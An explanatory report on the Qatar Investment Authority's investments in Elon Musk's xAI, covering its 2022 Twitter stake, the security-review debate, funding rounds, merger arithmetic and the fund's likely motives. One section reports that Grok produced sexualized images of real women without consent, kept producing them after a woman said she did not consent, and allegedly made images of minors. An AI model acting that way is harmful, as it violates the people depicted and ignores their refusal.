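# The Qatar Investment Authority's investments in Elon Musk's xAI

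## The fund, the company and Qatar's 2022 stake in Twitter

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which invests the savings of the State of Qatar, has invested several times in xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded. xAI named the fund among the investors in its $6 billion share sale of December 2024 and its $20 billion sale of January 2026. QIA also joined a $10 billion raise between the two, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025). It had gained an earlier stake by helping Musk buy Twitter in 2022, which he renamed X and later merged with xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in June, so any of these stakes QIA has kept are now stock in a public rocket, satellite and AI company.

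### The fund and the company

QIA is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. Qatar set it up in 2005 and funds it mainly with revenue from exports of liquefied natural gas. In *Qatar Investment Authority*, a profile published by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), which QIA helped to found, the fund states three aims: to create long-term value for the state and future generations, to support a competitive Qatari economy, and to stabilize that economy when necessary. Stakes in American technology companies fall under the first aim. Varghese (2026), in *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*, reported that Mohammed Saif al-Sowaidi, chief executive since 2024, told an audience in Doha in October 2026 that Qatar's leadership had created the fund to invest for the long term and preserve capital.

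QIA is part of the state but has its own legal personality and budget, according to Qatar Investment Authority's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a report on how it follows a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds. It answers to a Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investment, chaired by the Amir, Qatar's ruler. He also appoints QIA's board, and the one he named in March 2026 includes the finance minister and the minister of state for energy affairs, according to Doha News' *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026). It isn't clear from this how much say the Amir or his ministers have in any particular purchase, but an American official examining a QIA investment is dealing with a foreign government's money.

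The fund's size is an outside estimate, because QIA does not release comprehensive data on its holdings. *Qatar sets up wealth fund division for domestic investments* (Reuters, 2026) cites an estimate of $580 billion from the research firm Global SWF. Roughly a third of the assets are 45 Qatari state enterprises, which leaves about $390 billion for everything else if both figures are right. The income behind the fund has become less steady because the US-Israeli war on Iran and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz have stopped Qatar from exporting gas reliably. Al-Sowaidi said in October that the regional conflict had not changed the pace of QIA's investing.

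xAI is much younger. Musk founded it in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, which he had helped to start in 2015 and later left. It makes the Grok models, a family of large language models that people use mostly through a chatbot. Training such models takes great numbers of expensive chips, and xAI paid for much of this by selling shares in itself.

A private company usually raises money in funding rounds, each a sale of new shares to a group of investors. Rounds are lettered in order: xAI's December 2024 round was its Series C, and its January 2026 round was its Series E. The price per share implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. Bloomberg reported a valuation of $200 billion for the $10 billion raise of 2025. If that includes the new money, the buyers together got 5% of xAI, and the percentage held by any existing shareholder who bought no more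 fell by a twentieth. This effect, called dilution, doesn't necessarily make existing shareholders poorer, since a smaller share of a more valuable company can be worth more. But it does mean that a shareholder's percentage from one year can't be assumed to hold the next.

### The $375 million

Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion, or $54.20 a share, and then went looking for people to share the bill. By early May he had found 19. Musk (2022), in *Amendment No. 6 to Schedule 13D*, a filing with the US securities regulator, listed them with their commitments, $7.139 billion in all. Qatar Holding, a QIA subsidiary, promised $375 million in seventh place. These are the ten largest, with Prince Alwaleed's existing Twitter shares counted at the deal price:

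| Outside investor | Commitment ($ million) | Share of outside equity |
|---|---|---|
| Prince Alwaleed bin Talal (Saudi Arabia) | 1,894 | 26.5% |
| Lawrence J. Ellison's trust | 1,000 | 14.0% |
| Sequoia Capital | 800 | 11.2% |
| VyCapital | 700 | 9.8% |
| Binance | 500 | 7.0% |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | 400 | 5.6% |
| Qatar Holding | 375 | 5.3% |
| Aliya Capital Partners | 360 | 5.0% |
| Fidelity | 316 | 4.4% |
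| Brookfield | 250 | 3.5% |

Qatar's share of the company was roughly 1%, much smaller than its 5.3% share of the outside money. Its $375 million was 0.85% of the $44 billion price. A fairer comparison excludes bank loans, because lenders do not get shares. The $46.5 billion financing plan included $13 billion of bank debt. The other $33.5 billion was equity, if a loan Musk planned to take against his Tesla shares counts as his own money. Qatar's $375 million was 1.1% of that equity.

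The purchase was small for QIA, at less than 0.1% of its assets by today's estimate. It fitted the fund's strategy, which was already moving away from trophy property and toward technology companies, according to March 2022 Bloomberg reporting summarized in The New Arab's *Qatar fund contributes $375m to Elon Musk's Twitter buyout* (2022).

On May 16 the Qatar Investment Authority filed its own *Form SC 13D* (2022). US law requires this form from anyone who holds more than 5% of a listed company, alone or as a member of a group. At $54.20 a share, $375 million buys about 0.9% of Twitter, so the fund probably filed because of the group rule. Musk held 9.6% at the time, and he had warned in his filing that he and any co-investors who already owned Twitter shares might count as a group.

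The purchase closed on October 27, 2022, and Qatar received shares in Musk's new holding company. By then the price looked high. Bloomberg's *Musk's Twitter Investors Include Saudi Prince, Dorsey and Qatar* (2022) used an index of social media companies to estimate that the stakes existing shareholders had rolled over had lost about 40% of their value since April. At the same markdown, Qatar's $375 million investment would have been worth about $225 million in the week it paid. This is only a rough estimate because the shares were no longer being traded.

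### The argument over a security review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk, including deals that have already closed. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. CFIUS could not review Musk's own purchase because he is a US citizen, but his foreign partners' stakes could be subject to review. A 2018 law had extended the committee's powers from foreign takeovers to some minority stakes, including stakes in companies that hold sensitive personal data. A minority stake is covered only if the investor gets something beyond the shares, such as a board seat, a part in important decisions or access to certain kinds of nonpublic information. Whether CFIUS could review Qatar's 1% stake therefore depended on what else Qatar had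 been promised.

Officials began discussing a review before the deal closed, prompted by concerns about Musk himself rather than Qatar. According to *What if Biden spikes Elon Musk's Twitter deal at the last minute* (Jacobs and Mohsin, 2022), the Biden administration was uneasy because he had threatened to stop supplying his Starlink satellite service to Ukraine and had posted peace proposals favorable to Russia. It was also worried about his foreign investors, of whom the article named Qatar's fund, Prince Alwaleed and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

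Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, made the first prominent formal request for a review of the changes in Twitter's ownership. On October 31, he wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, asking for an immediate review (Murphy, 2022). His letter is almost wholly about Saudi Arabia, though people have sometimes cited it as a complaint about Gulf money in general. Murphy brought up the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the charge that Saudi Arabia had recruited Twitter employees to spy on users, and 88,000 accounts that Twitter had suspended over a Saudi-backed disinformation campaign. He mentioned Qatar once, adding its $375 million to the Saudi money to reach a joint stake of about 5%, of which Qatar held less than one percentage point. He accused Qatar of nothing, although the review he wanted would have covered its stake too.

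Two days later the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the terms, that large investors had signed confidential agreements with Musk and that those who put in $250 million or more got priority in access to information. The story, which the Press Herald also ran, named the Qatari fund among the investors who had put in at least that much. Lawyers call such terms information rights, meaning contractual rights to see a company's confidential information. They are common in private companies, whose shareholders have no public accounts to read.

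Ten of the 19 investors on Musk's May list met the threshold, and half of those were American, including Fidelity, so it was not a favor to foreign governments. The report was awkward because the Post's sources said the information at stake concerned Twitter's finances "and potentially its users". Any shareholder reads quarterly accounts, but a sovereign fund that could identify the people behind accounts or read private messages would have an intelligence source.

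The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, made the fullest case for government intervention. Its paper *The national security grounds for investigating Musk's Twitter acquisition* notes that foreign investors with links to states had put billions into the deal, that Twitter stored private data on tens of millions of Americans (including direct messages that the company could read), and that the platform mattered to US elections. The paper argues that President Biden would have strong grounds to block the purchase, or at least to make the investors linked to China, Qatar and Saudi Arabia sell their stakes. It adds that the Qatari investor's direct tie to its government had probably made a CFIUS filing compulsory.

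The case against Qatar in particular is thin. The Brookings analysts cited only its ownership and the size of its investment. Their examples of social media misuse were Saudi bots and Chinese propaganda, and their one example of a foreign investor taking an active role at Twitter was Binance, which planned to help with blockchain technology. They also acknowledged that minority stakes fall under CFIUS only if the investor gets access or influence. In early November 2022, the Post's anonymous sources were the main evidence that any investor had gotten either.

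Lawyers who had worked on such reviews doubted that this was enough. Tyler McGaughey ran the Treasury's CFIUS team day to day from 2019 to 2021. In The Hill's *Calls for CFIUS investigation of Twitter are misguided*, he argued that the committee had no jurisdiction over the foreign investors unless they had received special rights, such as vetoes, board or observer seats, or access to "material nonpublic technical information". He saw no sign of such rights in the public record and expected the contracts to rule them out to keep CFIUS away. He did not discuss the Post's report, but financial information would not have met his test because it is not technical. Emily Kilcrease, a former CFIUS coordinator at the Commerce Department, took a similar view in *U.S. Exploring Whether It Has Authority to Review Musk's Twitter Deal* (Stein, Menn and Siddiqui, 2022). She said a full review would need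 more than inside information about strategy and financial health, but she thought it made sense for officials to check.

Much depended on contracts that outsiders could not read, and one expert's view of the case changed. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University who had worked on CFIUS cases at the State Department, said in November that access to nonpublic information would give the committee jurisdiction, and that the terms the Post described would be enough. By February she was calling it "a very tenuous case". She said one likely obstacle was that the investors did not seem to have gained a board seat or access to nonpublic user data.

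The government's public position shifted in the meantime. Biden said after the November elections that Musk's ties to other countries were worth looking at. Yellen then told CBS News that she saw no basis for an inquiry. *Janet Yellen changes course and says she 'misspoke'* (Condon and Korte, 2022) reported that on November 30 she said she had misspoken, and that if there were risks, it would be appropriate for CFIUS to take a look. She would not say whether it was doing so.

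A federal investigation seems never to have got far. In early February 2023 two people aware of the matter said that federal authorities had no plans to open one, according to a news report reposted by the site Prasashan. One of them said that officials had not entirely ruled it out but were "pretty sure they don't have jurisdiction". Larry Ward, a national security lawyer at Dorsey & Whitney, told the same reporters that even the Saudi share, which was five times Qatar's, was probably too small. Later that year Bloomberg's sources said that the Treasury had ruled out a review on legal grounds, according to Syme's *The Biden administration considered probing Elon Musk's Twitter purchase*. Apart from Ward's comment, these accounts come from unnamed sources. CFIUS does not comment on its cases, and it announced no decision on this one.

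Even if CFIUS found that it lacked jurisdiction, the investors could still have seen sensitive information. The agreements stayed confidential, so the public never learned whether "information" meant only financial accounts and forecasts or also included user data, or whether Qatar's contract had an exception that kept such data from it. The February report went further than the November one by stating as fact that some foreign backers had special access to user data, but it offered no new evidence and did not name Qatar as one of them. No one has publicly shown that QIA asked for or received data on Twitter's users, and no one with access to the contracts has publicly ruled it out.

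QIA showed no regret about the investment. In December 2022 Musk polled Twitter's users on whether he should step down as head of the company, and the timing led to speculation that Middle Eastern investors had called him in to question his management. The fund's chief executive at the time, al-Sowaidi's predecessor, later said of Musk, "We trust his leadership in terms of turning around the company."

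## The December 2024 investment and the merger of xAI with X

QIA first bought shares in xAI itself at the end of 2024, in the company's $6 billion Series C round. On December 23, xAI (2024) announced that the round had closed and named 14 of the investors. They included QIA, the Oman Investment Authority, Abu Dhabi's technology investment company MGX, and Kingdom Holding, the Saudi investment company of Prince Alwaleed. The list also included Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock, Fidelity, Lightspeed, Morgan Stanley, Sequoia, Valor Equity Partners and Vy Capital. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD joined as "strategic investors".

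xAI said it would spend the money on infrastructure, products and research. It was then training Grok 3 and planned to double Colossus, its supercomputer, from 100,000 Nvidia processors to 200,000. Some of the new money was therefore likely to go to Nvidia, which was both an investor and a supplier.

Eight of the 14 named investors had not appeared in xAI's May 2024 announcement of its Series B: QIA, MGX, the Omani fund, BlackRock, Lightspeed, Morgan Stanley, Nvidia and AMD. That announcement had named Valor, Vy, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding. Both lists were incomplete, so QIA's absence from the earlier one alone doesn't prove that it was a new investor. But Bloomberg's *Qatar’s Wealth Fund QIA Plans to Back More AI Startups* (2025) also dates the fund's entry into xAI to the Series C.

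That is hard to reconcile with a Financial Times report, relayed by OODA Loop, that only investors from xAI's previous round could join this one. The rule may have had exceptions, or Musk may have let in investors who had helped him buy Twitter. The Information, which named QIA as a possible investor while xAI was still negotiating, described the fund as a major backer of the Twitter purchase.

### What xAI was worth

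xAI's announcement did not include a valuation. The usual figure of $50 billion comes from the Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Startup Is Valued at $50 Billion*, which reported in November that xAI had told investors it had raised $5 billion at that value. Kingdom Holding Company (2024) put the valuation at $45 billion, up from $25 billion in the Series B.

The two figures are probably valuations at the same share price, one before the new money and one after. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, gives the price of xAI's shares as $11.97 in the Series B and $21.65 in the Series C. Musk had valued xAI at $18 billion before the Series B, according to Fortune (2024), which implies about 1.5 billion shares at $11.97 each. The Series B added 585 million more. At the Series C price, those 2.09 billion shares were worth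 $45 billion, and the $6 billion of new money brought the total to about $51 billion.

This estimate ignores any shares xAI issued in other ways between the two rounds. If it is right, the Series C investors together bought just under 12% of xAI, or about 0.2% for each $100 million invested.

### What the Gulf investors disclosed

Kingdom Holding, which is listed on the Saudi stock exchange, disclosed the most. It told the exchange that it had invested 1.5 billion riyals ($400 million) from its own resources in the Series C, according to Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024). It had invested the same amount in the Series B. It did not disclose what percentage of xAI it received, but at $21.65 a share, its Series C investment bought about 0.8%.

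Oman's fund explained why it invested but did not say how much. In a press release four days before xAI published its list, the Oman Investment Authority (2024) said it wanted to diversify its international portfolio and profit from industries with room to grow. It also presented the purchase as a way to build on its investment in SpaceX, which had returned more than 37% a year, according to Sharikat Mubasher. Cabral (2024) reported that the fund's chairman called xAI an opportunity for Oman to benefit from leading technologies.

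xAI's list of investors in the round includes QIA, but the size of QIA's investment has not been published. The list is alphabetical, so QIA's place on it does not indicate how much it invested. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024) found that the regulatory filing for the round recorded 97 investors, with stakes as small as $77,593, but named none of them. Kingdom's $400 million investment is a poor guide to the size of QIA's, because QIA typically put about $100 million into a technology deal.

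### Why data mattered

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that QIA had invested in xAI partly because Musk had access to data from X and Tesla. The article draws on an interview with Mohammed Al-Hardan, who runs the fund's technology, media and telecommunications investments. It doesn't attribute this explanation to him or anyone else, so it could be the reporters' own understanding of the fund's reasoning.

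AI companies can buy the same chips and train on much of the same public text, but few of their owners also control a social network like X, which constantly produces new posts, or run a company like Tesla, which collects data from millions of cars. If that data made Grok better, xAI's shares would be worth more, and QIA would benefit without seeing any of the data. This differs from the 2022 concern that foreign investors might get access to Twitter users' information.

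In December 2024, xAI owned neither X's data nor Tesla's. It was already using X's posts to give Grok information about current events, but X was a separate company with its own shareholders and lenders. Tesla's data was harder to obtain because Tesla was a listed company and Musk owned only about a fifth of it. An investor who invested in xAI for the data was relying on Musk to keep making it available.

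### The terms of the merger

On March 28, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had acquired X in an all-stock merger, in which X's owners received shares in the merged company instead of cash. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). According to an unnamed xAI investor quoted by Bensinger in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, Musk did not ask investors for approval.

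SpaceX's filing confirms the date and gives the exchange ratio. Each X share became 2.776 shares of the merged company, and each xAI share became one.

Musk valued the merged company at $113 billion, with xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. X's owners received about 29% of the shares, and xAI's owners received the other 71%. An investor with 1% of xAI therefore ended up with about 0.71% of the merged company, which also owned X and owed X's debts. On paper, the investor's stake was still worth about $800 million.

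The table applies the same arithmetic to stakes Qatar might have had. The first row assumes, for illustration, that QIA had kept its Twitter stake, which was roughly 1% of the company in 2022.

| Holding before the merger | Share of the merged company | Value at Musk's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of X | 0.29% | $330 million |
| 1% of xAI | 0.71% | $800 million |
| $100 million of Series C shares (about 0.2% of xAI) | 0.14% | $156 million |

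These percentages are approximate, partly because X already owned some of xAI. Teslarati and others put X's stake at 25%, but the filing supports that figure only for xAI's first share sale, in which X got 250 million of the 1 billion shares. After the Series C, those 250 million shares were about a tenth of the company. Qatar would therefore have had a small indirect interest in xAI through X before it bought any xAI shares. The merger left X's xAI shares out of the exchange. If Musk's $80 billion valuation of xAI included them, X's owners ended up with nearly 32% of the merged company, and xAI's other investors kept about 77% of their old percentage instead of 71%.

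Qatar's two stakes also carried different rights. The Series C shares were preferred stock. If the company was sold or closed down, their holders could claim at least their purchase price of $21.65 a share before common shareholders got anything. The merger preserved this right. X's owners received common stock, which had no such protection. The difference matters little while a company's value is rising, but it would have made the former Twitter stake the riskier of the two in a collapse.

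At the effective interest rates in the filing, X's two main loans cost roughly $1.4 billion a year, nearly a quarter of what xAI had raised in its Series C. X had guaranteed the loans and pledged its own assets as security, so the lenders had a formal claim on X but not on the rest of xAI. But xAI's investors now owned X, which had to make those payments before it could earn anything for them.

### Was the price fair?

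Musk argued that the two companies' futures were "intertwined" and that they should combine their data, models, computing power, distribution and staff. The merger gave xAI a permanent right to X's posts and a ready audience for Grok, and it gave X's investors a share in a business that was growing much faster than a social network. Fabrizio Carpanini, a corporate lawyer at Dorsey, said in AGBI's *Gulf investors ‘rewarded’ as Musk’s xAI absorbs X* (2025) that the people who had backed the Twitter purchase got "a slice of a bigger pie". Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, thought the merger might be the first of several attempts to make Musk's companies work together.

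The valuations are open to question because Musk controlled both companies and set both prices. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Bensinger it was no coincidence that the $45 billion price for X, including debt, was $1 billion more than Musk had paid for Twitter. The entrepreneur Ahmad Shadid told AGBI that the figure reflected strategic priorities rather than X's market value, given the advertisers it had lost.

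Even at the price Musk set for X, Qatar had not made money on Twitter. That price valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt, slightly less than the $33.5 billion of equity in the 2022 financing plan. If X had issued no other shares in the meantime, Qatar's $375 million investment was worth about $370 million after two and a half years.

The ratio between the two valuations mattered more than their size. If Musk had doubled both, X's owners would still have received 29% of the merged company. xAI's valuation had also risen, to $80 billion, more than 50% above its value after the Series C three months earlier. Bensinger cited a media report that xAI had recently raised $10 billion at a valuation of $75 billion, which would support Musk's figure, but SpaceX's filing lists no series of xAI shares that matches it.

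A better test is to compare the last valuations that Musk had not set alone. xAI was worth about $51 billion after the Series C. Fidelity, which owned shares in X, had cut its valuation of the company to $12 billion by late 2024, according to TechSpot. If that figure is for the shares alone, X's owners would have been due 19% of the merged company, not 29%. This probably overstates the problem, because X's prospects improved that winter. Advertisers had begun to return, and in February the banks that had been unable to sell X's loans for two years sold most of what they still held. But X would have needed a large recovery to justify 29%.

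The question can't be answered from SpaceX's accounts, which don't record X at the $33 billion price. Because Musk controlled both xAI and X, the accountants treated the merger as a reorganization and combined the two companies at their existing book values.

If X was overpriced, its owners gained at the expense of xAI's. QIA probably owned shares in both companies. An investor with the same percentage of each would have lost as much on xAI as it gained on X. If QIA still owned 1% of X, an inflated price for X would have helped it overall unless it owned at least 1% of xAI. A 1% stake in xAI would have cost about $510 million in the Series C, five times what QIA usually spent on a technology deal.

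Prince Alwaleed, who had also invested in both companies, publicly welcomed the merger. He said he had asked for it and that it would bring the value of his and Kingdom Holding's investments to between $4 billion and $5 billion.

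## The later funding rounds and Qatar's reasons for joining them

QIA bought more of xAI after the merger, but it is less clear how many times. In September 2025 an unnamed person told Bloomberg that the fund had joined a new funding round, but Musk denied that the round was happening. In January 2026 xAI itself named QIA among the buyers of its Series E shares. SpaceX's filings suggest that both accounts refer to a single share sale.

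### The September report and Musk's denial

On September 19, 2025, a person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that xAI had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) listed QIA, Valor, and Prince Alwaleed, through Kingdom Holding, among the investors. CNBC reported the same amount and valuation that day. Musk replied on X, "Fake news. xAI is not raising any capital right now." His reply, as quoted in The Financial Express' *Musk says xAI is not raising capital after CNBC report* (2025), did not mention QIA. Ten days later, Bloomberg reported QIA's participation as fact, but this adds little evidence if it relied on the same person.

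Musk's denial isn't strong evidence either, because he repeatedly denied reports of xAI's fundraising that year. In July, after Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025) reported talks about a $10 billion raise, he wrote that xAI was "not seeking funding right now" and had plenty of capital. In November, CNBC reported that xAI had added $5 billion to the September money, bringing its Series E to $15 billion. Reuters' *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025) covered his denial. Less than two months later, xAI announced that its Series E had exceeded its $15 billion target.

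xAI's press office was no more help. It answered Reuters' questions in November with the words "Legacy Media Lies". It sent the same answer in January, when Reuters was asking about a round xAI had just announced, according to Reuters' *QIA, others back xAI in $20b upsized Series E funding round*.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists each series of preferred stock that xAI sold, with its price. By December 31, 2025, investors held 179.2 million Series E shares, bought at $75.46 each for a total of $13.5 billion. So xAI did raise well over $10 billion at a high valuation in 2025. Musk's post could still have been accurate on the day he wrote it, if the money had already arrived or if investors had promised it but xAI had not yet issued the shares.

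Only the Series E fits the September report. The Series D, sold earlier in 2025, cost $36.56 a share, less than half the Series E price, which implies a valuation nearer $110 billion than $200 billion, and there is no series between the two. CNBC's November report also treated the September money as the start of the Series E. QIA may therefore have made one purchase that was reported twice, or bought in two installments at the same price.

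The filing doesn't show which, because its table of share series omits the buyers' names and the dates of sales within the year. The claim that QIA had joined by September still depends on Bloomberg's source, although xAI later included two of the three investors that person named, QIA and Valor, on its own list.

### The Series E

xAI (2026) announced on January 6 that it had completed the round and raised $20 billion. It named Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, QIA, MGX and Baron Capital, with Nvidia and Cisco as strategic investors. Five of those eight, including QIA, had also been on its Series C list. The company said the money would pay for more computing infrastructure, new products and research. It was then training Grok 5, and it claimed about 600 million monthly users across X and the Grok apps.

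xAI did not disclose what each investor had paid or how much of the $20 billion was debt, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. SpaceX's filing helps with the debt. xAI had authorized 265 million Series E shares, and at $75.46 each they come to $20.0 billion, so the headline figure was probably all equity. This isn't proof, since a company can authorize more shares than it sells. xAI was also borrowing outside the round: by the end of 2025 it owed $4.5 billion under a deal with Valor for computing hardware.

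The round was announced as completed, but six days earlier a third of the authorized shares were still unissued. Later in January, Tesla agreed to buy $2 billion of Series E stock, subject to regulatory approval. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion shortly before the SpaceX merger. Humain's disclosure puts its share of the round at 15%, but there is no such figure for QIA.

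xAI did not publish a valuation either. *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) gave an expected figure of $230 billion. Musk's pay provides a rough check on that figure. In November 2025, xAI promised him shares in stages, the first due once the company reached a valuation of $213 billion and raised at least $2 billion from investors. He met that condition before the SpaceX merger.

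The $230 billion valuation is hard to reconcile with September's $200 billion. If everyone paid $75.46 a share, another $10 billion of investment would have raised the valuation only to $210 billion. The difference may come from how employees' stock options were counted, or one of the figures may be wrong.

The share price is more certain than either valuation, and it had risen to three and a half times what Series C investors paid a year earlier. At that price, each $100 million QIA invested in the Series C was worth about $349 million on paper. A new investment of $100 million bought about 0.2% of xAI in December 2024 but only about 0.04% in the Series E.

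### The outcry over Grok's images

The announcement came while people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women into sexualized images without their consent. On the same day, Fortune published an interview with Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator whose photographs users had altered in this way. She said that after she told Grok she did not consent, it acknowledged this and then produced more explicit images. She also said she had seen inappropriate images of minors that Grok had made.

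Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That put the responsibility on users rather than on xAI, whose model made the images. xAI's funding announcement did not mention the controversy and listed Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, among the year's achievements. Gizmodo called the press release "conveniently timed".

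Neither QIA nor any other investor in the round is known to have responded publicly to the scandal. Hinchliffe, who argued that the fundraising showed where the industry's priorities lay, quoted no investors. Investors already held two-thirds of the Series E shares by New Year's Eve, so not all of them necessarily weighed the scandal before investing. But it became a business risk for all of them. By early February xAI faced "mounting regulatory scrutiny" over the images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

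### What QIA has said

QIA has said little about xAI in particular. Most of what it has said about AI comes from two Bloomberg interviews, one before the Series E and one after.

Al-Hardan told Bloomberg at the start of September 2025, before the reports of the new round, that QIA was increasing its technology deals from between 10 and 15 a year to as many as 25. It kept its stakes in startups below 15% and usually invested $100 million per deal, though sometimes as little as $25 million. He acknowledged that many AI companies were "still not mature" and that investing in them always carried risk.

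In 2023, QIA backed Builder.ai, a British startup that promised to let people make apps with little or no programming. The company collapsed after investors discovered that its former chief executive had allegedly inflated its sales. QIA had a board seat but learned of the problem only in late 2024. Al-Hardan declined to discuss it. Bloomberg reports that QIA "now" invests less per deal, which suggests that QIA learned from Builder.ai, but does not report that the collapse was the reason for the change.

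Al-Hardan's figure of $100 million was for a typical deal, so it doesn't establish how much QIA invested in xAI. He said there were exceptions, such as a "significant check" for the software company Databricks in 2023. Al-Sowaidi, the chief executive, also planned to favor bigger deals and larger companies. The 15% ceiling doesn't help estimate the investment either, because 15% of xAI at the Series E valuation would have cost about $34 billion.

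Two weeks after the Series E announcement, Al-Sowaidi told Bloomberg in Davos that QIA would be more selective about AI in the coming year (*Qatar Wealth Fund CEO Signals Nuanced Approach to AI Investments*, 2026). He was worried about "short-term heat", meaning businesses that trade on momentum instead of building lasting value. He said that after five or six years, an investor should be able to judge a company's likely revenue and its effect on productivity, and that QIA would back companies that passed this test "more significantly". He listed xAI among the companies the fund had backed but did not explain why the fund had invested in it.

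When President Trump visited the Middle East in May 2025, Qatar pledged to invest an additional $500 billion in the US over ten years, nearly as much as QIA's entire estimated assets. Al-Sowaidi said the plan was on track and that the fund might well exceed it. His reason for investing there was that the US accounts for about 30% of the world economy but, by his estimate, 60% of what a fund like QIA can invest in.

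Qatar Investment Authority's *Newsroom* lists no item on xAI from late September 2025 to October 2026, a period that includes the January announcement. It does have items on QIA's larger stakes in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in February and May 2026. It also covers investments in AI chips, robots and space stations, and one in a funding round of only $80 million.

### Was it a bet on profit?

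The simplest explanation is that QIA expected to make money. Fidelity and Baron, which manage money for American savers and had no diplomatic motive, bought into the same round. Demand was strong enough for xAI to sell $5 billion more than it had planned. QIA also had a large paper gain on the shares it already held, and it had backed Musk before, at Twitter and at Neuralink, his brain implant company.

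Al-Hardan's view of the industry supports this reading. He expected the companies that build AI models, which were all losing money, to become profitable in different lines of business. He thought Anthropic had found its niche in selling to businesses. An investor who believes this has good reason to buy stakes in several AI companies rather than try to pick a single winner. The fund's reported interest in Musk's data also suggests that it invested for profit.

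The price was the investment's weak point. SpaceX's AI division, which combines xAI and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, so at a $230 billion valuation, Series E investors were paying about 72 times revenue. The division lost $6.4 billion from operations that year and spent another $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings. xAI was also less than three years old, too young to meet Al-Sowaidi's test. Anthropic, founded in 2021, came closer and was the company QIA publicly backed again in 2026. The xAI purchase looks more like the AI investments Al-Sowaidi was warning about than the ones he said he wanted, though that doesn't make it a mistake or a political favor.

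### Was Qatar keeping up with its neighbors?

Sara Bazoobandi, who studies Middle Eastern funds at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, told Bloomberg that QIA had gone into technology and AI for strategic reasons and to avoid "falling behind" more prominent Gulf states. She compared the region's funds to flying geese, saying that when one enters a new market, the rest tend to follow.

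Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) set up multibillion-dollar funds for AI models, chips and data centers while Qatar was moving more cautiously. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024. Hancock reported that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economy by the end of the decade, and that the UAE wants it to contribute 40% by 2031. Qatar created its own AI company, Qai, as a QIA subsidiary, and in December 2025 Qai agreed to a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the investment firm Brookfield.

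Rivalry may well have made QIA readier to invest in AI, but it doesn't explain as well why QIA chose xAI at the price it paid. Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding were the only Gulf investors that had clearly invested in xAI before QIA. Humain, which is backed by the Saudi state, invested a year after QIA. QIA was also the only Gulf fund among the more than 20 investors that Anthropic named in September 2025, so if Gulf funds were following one another, QIA was among the leaders. A small stake in an American laboratory also does little to build an AI industry in Qatar, which is the purpose of Qai.

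### Was it buying influence?

In July 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of xAI's competitor Anthropic, told his staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He had previously argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, in part so that others could not overpower them.

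Amodei went ahead because Anthropic needed the capital to keep up with its competitors, according to The American Bazaar, which quoted him as writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are". He thought it was difficult for a business to follow the rule that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". Less than two months later, Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor.

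His message was about Anthropic, but the point about enrichment applies equally to xAI. If xAI's shares rise, the Qatari state gets richer, however passive its fund is. An investor's control depends instead on its votes, its special rights and how badly the company needs it.

QIA's Series E shares gave it almost no votes. Each carried one vote, while each of the 750 million Series A shares carried ten. All the Series E shares together would have had at most about 3% of the votes, and a new $100 million holding would have had less than 0.02%. QIA could have negotiated other rights, as large Twitter investors reportedly did in 2022, but neither xAI's announcement nor Bloomberg's September report mentions any.

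An investor can also have influence because a company expects to need its money again, and xAI kept needing money. But after raising $5 billion more than its target, xAI could have done without any one investor, unless that investor was very large.

QIA's other investments give mixed evidence about whether it seeks influence over the companies it backs. Ping Wu, who runs Cresta, an AI customer service company that QIA backed, said the fund had shown little appetite for interfering and called it "patient, permanent capital". But a chief executive is unlikely to criticize his own investor in public, and QIA took a board seat at Builder.ai. QIA also owns stakes in two competing laboratories, which fits a fund that is diversifying better than a government trying to steer one of them.

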